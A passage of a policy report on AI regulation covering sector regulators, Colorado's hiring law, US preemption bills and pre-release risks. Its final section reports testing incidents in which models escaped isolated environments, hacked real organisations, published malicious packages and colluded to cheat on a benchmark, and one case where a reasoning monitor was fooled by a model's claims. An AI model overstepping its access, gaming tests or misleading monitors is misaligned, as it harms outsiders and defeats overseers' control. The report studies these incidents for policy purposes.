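Lawmakers can also leave AI to the authorities that already oversee a sector. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before sale. The manufacturer declares an intended use and, for most AI devices, must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This often requires no new clinical trial. Software that only advises a doctor may be exempt from review if the doctor can check the basis for its advice.

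The FDA handles updates better than the EU does. A manufacturer can submit a plan that specifies which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what limits it will observe. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, so it does not have to freeze an old design to keep its legal status.

Review before sale misses some problems with AI medical devices. Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been involved in 182 recalls, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures don't measure how many patients were harmed, and recalls can also show that monitoring works. The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers and does not generally require hospitals to check whether an authorised tool works on their own patients.

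The EU moved slightly towards sector-specific rules for AI in 2026. It exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028. Cuatrecasas notes that the Parliament wanted the same treatment for every type of regulated product. Medical devices remained subject to both the AI Act and their own sector's rules, though manufacturers can combine some of the paperwork.

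The United Kingdom relies much more heavily on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and asked regulators to apply them within their existing powers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works for online platforms, data protection and financial services. Finance has one of the stronger systems, because the Financial Conduct Authority can hold named senior managers responsible for their part of the business, whatever technology it uses.

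Recruitment has no comparable regulator. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several makers of AI recruitment tools and reported in 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The companies accepted the office's almost 300 recommendations in full or in part. But the audits were voluntary, and a different body enforces discrimination law. Relying on existing regulators makes use of their sector knowledge but leaves gaps where no regulator is clearly in charge.

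### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was closer to the European approach. Priebe and Riley (2026) write that it "imported the conceptual architecture of the EU AI Act". It required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI consumer protection law in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). A year later, Polis and other leading Democrats, including the attorney general who would have enforced the law, asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027. Lawmakers could not agree on substantive changes and only delayed the start from February to June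 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026).

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the company's six constitutional claims, including an argument that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

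The court did not rule on xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act before the state replaced the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The judge's order gave xAI 28 days after a new law or final rules to renew its challenge (HR Dive, 2026), but the new law removed many of the provisions at issue. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, suggests that some or all of xAI's claims may therefore be moot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) still describes the lawsuit as a possible cause of further delay.

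DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination as the main loss under Colorado's new law. The law requires companies to give people information and a way to challenge decisions. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public services. The maker of a hiring tool counts as a "developer" even if another company trained the model it uses.

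Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the maker of an AI hiring tool must tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and important updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

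If the tool shortlists a smaller share of women than of equally qualified men, each rejected woman may receive a notice, but she won't see the pattern. SB 26-189 does not require the employer or the tool's maker to look for it, whereas the 2024 law would have required them to do so in advance. State discrimination law still applies, and a lawsuit might uncover the pattern later.

Enforcement may also be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing legal action. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

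The attorney general published draft rules in October and said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked that the duties take effect at least 12 months after the rules are final. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on schedule, on the same day as California's new regulations on automated decisions.

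### Do duties on employers work?

The best evidence comes from New York City, where a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

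If a tool shortlists 15% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. American agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require the employer to act on it.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, had 155 students search, as a job applicant might, for the audit reports and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers using certain automated hiring tools. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% in each case. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry great weight in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore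 can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool.

A later official audit could examine more than the companies' websites. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is not surprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them.

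Colorado's notices might produce more complaints, because rejected applicants will learn that a tool was involved. Colorado's law applies whenever a tool's output has more than a trivial effect on a decision, which makes it harder for employers to decide that they are exempt. But Colorado, like New York, lets employers judge first whether the law applies to them.

Colorado and the EU both rely on human review, but reviewers can follow biased AI advice. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without its advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and faced no penalty for discriminating, so real employers may do better. Still, legally requiring someone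 to check the tool's ranking will achieve little if that person has no time or reason to disagree with it.

### Agents that cross sectors

Sector rules depend on knowing in advance what a system will be used for. If a supermarket chain tells an AI agent to fill ten vacancies, the agent might write the advertisements, summarise CVs, search for applicants online, reject some and offer others a wage. Colorado's law excludes a tool that only summarises information for a person to review, but covers one whose recommendations affect who gets the job. The agent could go from excluded to covered in one afternoon without any change to its software.

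Reed and colleagues distinguish between goals, which the user still sets, and means, which the agent chooses. Users may therefore know exactly what they asked for and still not foresee what the agent will do. An agent can also recruit other agents, or change its behavior over time as it responds to new information.

This undermines a basic assumption of sector regulation, that a company understands its own risks and can control them. The software firm may keep a weakness secret or not know about it. Some risks appear only when components from several companies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the agent primarily responsible, but also regulate its suppliers according to what each knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

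The AI Act's technical requirements are also hard to apply to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a test of accuracy needs a correct answer to compare with. An object-recognition tool can be tested against labelled images, but there is no correct answer for an agent that divides scarce housing aid among families, because it has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

Testing may also fail to predict an agent's performance elsewhere. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models are more capable, but a provider still can't assume that an agent tested in one workplace will behave the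 same way in another.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can fill some of these gaps, because a court doesn't have to predict a use of AI to assign responsibility for it afterward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American applicant rejected from more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software many of the employers used, for discrimination. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let other applicants over 40 join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, but they showed that a tool's maker can't assume that only its customers will face such claims.

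Under Colorado's new law, courts in a discrimination case must divide fault between the AI tool's maker and the employer according to what each did. The maker is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the maker intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a large supplier could use its standard contract to pass the whole cost to a small employer.

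From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If a defect in a triage tool delayed treatment and injured a patient, the patient could claim against the tool's maker, and perhaps against the developer of its underlying model as the maker of a defective component. A rejected job applicant could not use these rules, because they don't cover discrimination, or lost earnings without an injury. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

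AI agents make fault harder to establish. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and for machines generally depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. If the supermarket chain chose a reputable agent, limited its access and monitored it, an applicant harmed by something nobody expected might have no negligence claim. A discrimination claim may be easier, because in many countries an employer can be liable for a practice that unintentionally puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

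## The American attempt to divide development from deployment, 2025–2026

Colorado and other states can enforce their AI laws only as long as Congress lets them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also displace every state law on a subject, including laws that don't conflict with federal law. Lawyers call both preemption. A federal law sets a floor if states can add stricter rules, and a ceiling if they can't.

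The case for a ceiling is stronger for models than for products built on them. A software firm can show an extra notice only to job applicants in Colorado. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it in every state, so one state's rule on training may in practice apply to the whole country. Opponents reply that Congress may replace the state rules with weaker ones or none.

### From a moratorium to a dividing line

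In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It did not distinguish between rules on training and rules on hiring tools, and it offered almost no federal rules to replace the state laws. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

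President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order calling for a single national framework. An executive order cannot displace state laws by itself, so Trump directed officials to draft legislation for Congress and to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told them not to propose preempting state child safety laws.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill to put the order into law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that she wanted "one federal rulebook for AI". The White House published its own framework the same month. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter with consequences for national security, but to let states keep their general laws against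 fraud and harm to children. It also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, adopted the same dividing line but rejected the advice about a regulator. On 4 June they and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Trahan had already faced considerable criticism for considering preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

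### What Section 121 covered

Section 121 of the draft would have barred states from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an article in the newsletter *Out of Control*, sets out the three definitions that the section's effect depends on.

A model is "the set of parameter values or weights" that define a function learned from training data. This definition is close to the narrow one that Sun and colleagues recommend, so it leaves out a chatbot's standing instructions and simple filters.

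Development means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting its training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to deploy.

Deploying a model means making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software", so the company that trained the model deploys it by releasing it. Under EU law, the deployer would instead be the hospital or employer that uses the finished system.

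The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the main exceptions to the preemption of state law. States would keep their laws of general applicability, such as a ban on discrimination that applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. People could still bring common law claims, such as negligence. States could also regulate the use and deployment of AI, including products that other companies build on a model. The preemption would end three years after the act became law.

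Suppose a developer tests a model and then releases it, and another company uses it to run a chatbot. Section 121 would displace a state rule on how to carry out the tests, but not a rule requiring the chatbot to tell users that it is a machine. A rule requiring the developer to publish its test results on the day of release is harder to classify, because testing is part of development but publication happens at deployment.

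The time limit matters less than it may seem. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, worries more about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about the ones they already have. He expects AI risks to grow and state lawmakers to become more willing to act on them. Three years is also a long time in AI, where the best models can change several times a year.

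### What the draft offered in exchange

Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have created substantial federal duties. A developer with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California requires, and hire a licensed auditor to check its work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and receive up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

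Some of these duties were stronger than the state ones, and others were weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the federal definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered thefts of model weights that New York and Illinois leave out. But it omitted a model's deception of its developer, which the state laws include. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would have become 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

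Bullock thinks the federal government could also enforce such duties better than a state could. Illinois will let AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and auditors who want more business may compete by being lenient. CAISI could limit this by setting standards for audits and revoking bad auditors' licences. Bullock also writes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very brief safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, while the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality.

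The draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. It protected employees who reported a violation of federal AI law but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office has signalled that it might fix both problems. Bullock also doubts that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make AI safety a priority. He considers the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

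### Can anyone fix a model after training?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to dividing development from deployment. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that a company offering another developer's model through an app has neither the training data nor the weights, so only the developer can correct a biased or dangerous model. A state that could regulate only deployment would therefore be requiring safety changes from companies that cannot make them.

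ARI also argues that when an AI system discriminates, the records of how it was trained may be the best evidence of what went wrong, and only developers have these records. Few companies design a system to discriminate, and even developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

A model's problems can sometimes be fixed without further training. Lee and colleagues brought GPT-4o's triage ratings closer to those of nurses without changing its weights, and an employer can have a biased hiring tool adjusted or buy another. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safety training could become less effective during long conversations, which is a reason to add safeguards outside the model as well.

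ARI is more convincing about harms that begin with the training data. A filter can stop a music generator from imitating a named singer, but it cannot remove the singer's recordings from the data. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter. Only the developer can say with confidence what it tested before release, which is why the state frontier laws put their duties on developers.

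Even when only the developer can fix a problem, a state may not have to regulate the developer directly. It could hold a chatbot's operator responsible for what the chatbot tells children, and the operator could then demand a safer model from its supplier or change suppliers. Car makers put similar pressure on the companies that sell them brakes. The approach works less well when a small operator has to accept a large developer's standard terms, and it would fail if a court decided that the law on operators was in effect a law on training.

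### Wording or effect

Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any state law that mentioned AI. It is probably broader than "expressly regulates", a phrase from a federal law on junk email that covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject.

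The closest comparison is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012. Federal law prevents states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had barred slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that could not walk. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, which is not quite right but does not affect the argument.) California argued that a ban on sales was different from a rule about operations. The Court disagreed, finding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If sales bans were exempt, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

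By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid Section 121 by banning the sale of any chatbot whose model had not passed the state's own test during development. Bullock concludes that the draft would probably preempt a law that functions mainly to regulate development, or one that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI.

The comparison has limits. Bullock accepts that the meat law's preemption clause is broader than Section 121. In the same decision, the Court distinguished California's rule from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which it thought were further removed from the work that federal inspectors oversee. A court could similarly decide that a rule on chatbots affects training only indirectly. Section 121 also protected laws on what happens after deployment, which would make a judge less likely to read it broadly.

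*Out of Control* makes the simpler objection that Bullock often writes about regulating "AI development", while the draft refers to the development of an AI *model*. Companies release perhaps dozens of significant frontier models a year, but they and others build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, probably millions. State laws often use "developer" for someone who builds a system. Under the draft, much of what those laws call development would therefore count as deployment or as something that happens after it.

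A court could accept Bullock's test and still leave most state laws in place, because few of them have the effect of regulating how anyone trains a model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* lists those that do: the frontier laws, parts of California's AB 2013 (which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data), and a few California privacy rules, including one on using personal information to train decision-making tools. Trahan's office also expected the draft to preempt AB 2013 and part of another California law, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026).

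*Out of Control* is right that the missing word matters, but the line between a model and a system is less clear than the article suggests, because the draft counts fine-tuning as development. A small firm that fine-tunes a language model on old job applications changes the model's weights, so it may be developing a model even if it thinks it is building a hiring tool.

The legal dispute also depends on the technical one. If ARI is right that many harms can be fixed only in training, more state laws would fail Bullock's test, because companies could obey them only by changing how they train their models. If filters, instructions and human review can fix most harms, the same test would preempt far fewer laws.

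### Three state laws under both readings

Section 121 would displace most of California's SB 53 on either reading, because the law's duties mainly concern how developers handle catastrophic risks. A few parts might survive, such as the duty to report an incident that happens after release, which arguably concerns events after deployment.

The difference is much larger for Colorado's 2026 law, SB 26-189. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt it. *Out of Control* replies that the law concerns tools for making decisions about people, and that most of the developers it covers do not develop models. On this reading, the law would survive except for some duties on companies that supply a model for such a tool.

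An employer can provide the notices, explanations and human reviews the law requires without changing a model, so these duties should pass even Bullock's test. The tool maker's duty to disclose categories of training data is harder to classify. If the maker only wrote instructions for another company's model, it has not developed a model. If it fine-tuned the model, a court might treat a duty to describe the fine-tuning data as regulation of development. Two firms selling similar tools could then have different duties.

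Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is the hardest of the three to classify. It requires anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public to disclose certain information, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. The law expressly does not make a model's developer liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

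*Out of Control* argues that the last provision shows Idaho is not regulating model development. An operator can comply through age checks, parental controls, filters, human review and messages that direct a user to a crisis line. Bullock classes the law as one the draft might or might not preempt, because an operator may realistically need to train or fine-tune the model to meet some of the law's duties. ARI goes further and argues that the only way to comply with laws requiring chatbots to be incapable of encouraging self-harm is to train the model differently.

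The answer probably varies by duty. A label that says "you are talking to a machine" does not involve training. A crisis procedure can run outside the model, with a filter that scans messages and a person who follows up. But if a state required that a chatbot never encourage a child to keep a secret from a parent, however the child worded the question, a filter might miss too many cases, and the operator might have to fine-tune the model. A judge would need evidence about how well filters work, and that evidence could change as models and filters improve. The many operators that do not train their own models would be useful witnesses, because if they can comply, the law does not require training.

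| State law | Narrow reading (*Out of Control*) | Broad reading (Bullock) | Main reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly falls | Mostly falls | None, since it directly addresses model development |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mostly survives | Falls, though the employer's duties have a good case for surviving | Whether building or fine-tuning a tool counts as developing a model |
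| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Survives | Uncertain | Whether operators can comply without changing the model |

Lawyers who commented on the draft also disagreed about chatbots. In *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the exception for activities after deployment would protect many of these laws, but not necessarily those that required a company to change how it trains, tests or designs a model before release.

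Texas law forbids developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing one with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock expects the draft to preempt these bans because they concern development. *Out of Control* replies that the bans concern systems, and that Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. This reply is incomplete, since Texas could wait until a company deployed the system and then penalise the company for how it had developed it. But the bans' reference to systems supports the narrow reading.

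The sponsors could have settled much of this by naming the laws they meant to displace, or by stating that every law on chatbots and children would survive. Bullock suggests limiting preemption to state laws on frontier safety, so that Congress would replace state audits, transparency reports and incident reports with federal versions. He thinks this would win over many of the draft's opponents. It would also avoid asking child-safety groups to give up state protections for a bill with none of its own.

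### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The Great American AI Act attracted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers did not expect the bill to get through committee. Around the same time, in June, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict access to one of Anthropic's models. This persuaded Bullock and others that the government needed clearer legal powers.

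On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though officials could change this threshold. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also hire licensed auditors. An under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and oversee the auditors, and state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports.

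Leaving out the June draft's chapters on schools, jobs and research made the bill much easier to debate, but the argument over state regulation continued. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' summary still promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Congress was also slow to act on other AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

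Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft, first reported by Reuters, that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The state frontier laws did not include a duty of care, though California's vetoed SB 1047 had, so the Senate draft would have added a new obligation in exchange for overriding those laws.

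The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was still hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. His opposition made any bargain harder to strike, since a president who dislikes new duties for companies may prefer preemption without them.

Anthropic then circulated its own draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have preempted some state AI laws and relied on independent evaluators whom developers could pay. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

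The figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the risks a developer must assess and write about. Anthropic's draft would have used its figures to decide when the government could act, but an evaluator can rarely show in advance that a disaster is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might have made blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June.

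### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December, the leading proposals no longer sought to preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

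The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would evaluate models, but the government would set no binding safety standards. Developers could therefore choose different methods, but this may bring back the problem Bullock found in the June draft, where an auditor could criticise weak safeguards but it was unclear what the developer then had to do.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do much of the evaluation. Licensing makes the government's power easy to understand, since a model without a licence cannot be released. It also concentrates the decision at release, by which time a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

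The SAFE AI Act would apply at more stages. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or public release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers could be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. For example, if an agent broke into a hospital's network while doing an unrelated task, the hospital might have a claim against the agent's developer even without a contract between them.

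The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A state would struggle to enforce rules like these because a developer could move the work to another state.

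| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposed in the House | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft in the House |
| Main target | How frontier developers manage risk | Release of advanced models | Development, internal use, release and some later harm |
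| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Strongest powers | Blocking dangerous models | Refusing approval for release | Blocking release, emergency halts, limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy saying that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Support for state authority over AI therefore extends beyond Democrats. Obernolte, who had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for preemption, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though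 Trahan said they were still talking.

A federal floor avoids the argument over where development ends, because states may regulate on either side of the line. An Idaho judge would not have to decide whether a chatbot operator could comply without retraining a model. The drawback is that a large developer might have to report the same incident to federal officials and to several states, each with its own deadline and definitions. This burden would be fairly small while state laws remain as similar as those of California, New York and Illinois, but it would grow if other states wrote very different ones. Even with a federal floor, a state law would be preempted if it made it impossible to obey a federal one.

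Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, or in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. The commerce secretary, however, could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. All three proposals lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but to enact the proposals they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The frontier laws in New York and Illinois, and Colorado's law on automated decisions, are due to take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

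## Risks that arise before a model is released, 2026

An AI agent that can use a computer may harm outsiders while its developer is still training it. But the MONITOR Act would make a model's release the point of decision, and the EU's AI Act applies mainly once a company sells or supplies a model. Product law usually works this way because a product such as a toaster can't harm its buyer before it leaves the factory.

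In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks, lets it run code on a virtual computer and rewards the attempts that succeed. If that computer can reach the internet, so can the model. The developer then tests the model's dangerous abilities, often with the usual filters turned off. Internal deployment follows, in which the developer uses the model within its own organisation before, or instead of, releasing it publicly. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A developer may keep a model for its own research and never release it, in which case duties triggered by release never begin.

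### The testing incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

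The problem had started in training. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages, and some got onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a resulting outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected software and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon online again. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

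The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced it.

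Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

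Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it revised this, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated.

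The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

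AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Some tasks were also misconfigured and appeared to have no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where a legitimate solution was available. In October AISI replayed the scenario, and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

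All three organisations were investigating their own tests, in which they had reduced safeguards and asked the models to hack something. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would do this for ordinary customers. But the leading developers run such tests routinely, so the conditions were not unusual for models in development.

### What EU law covers before release

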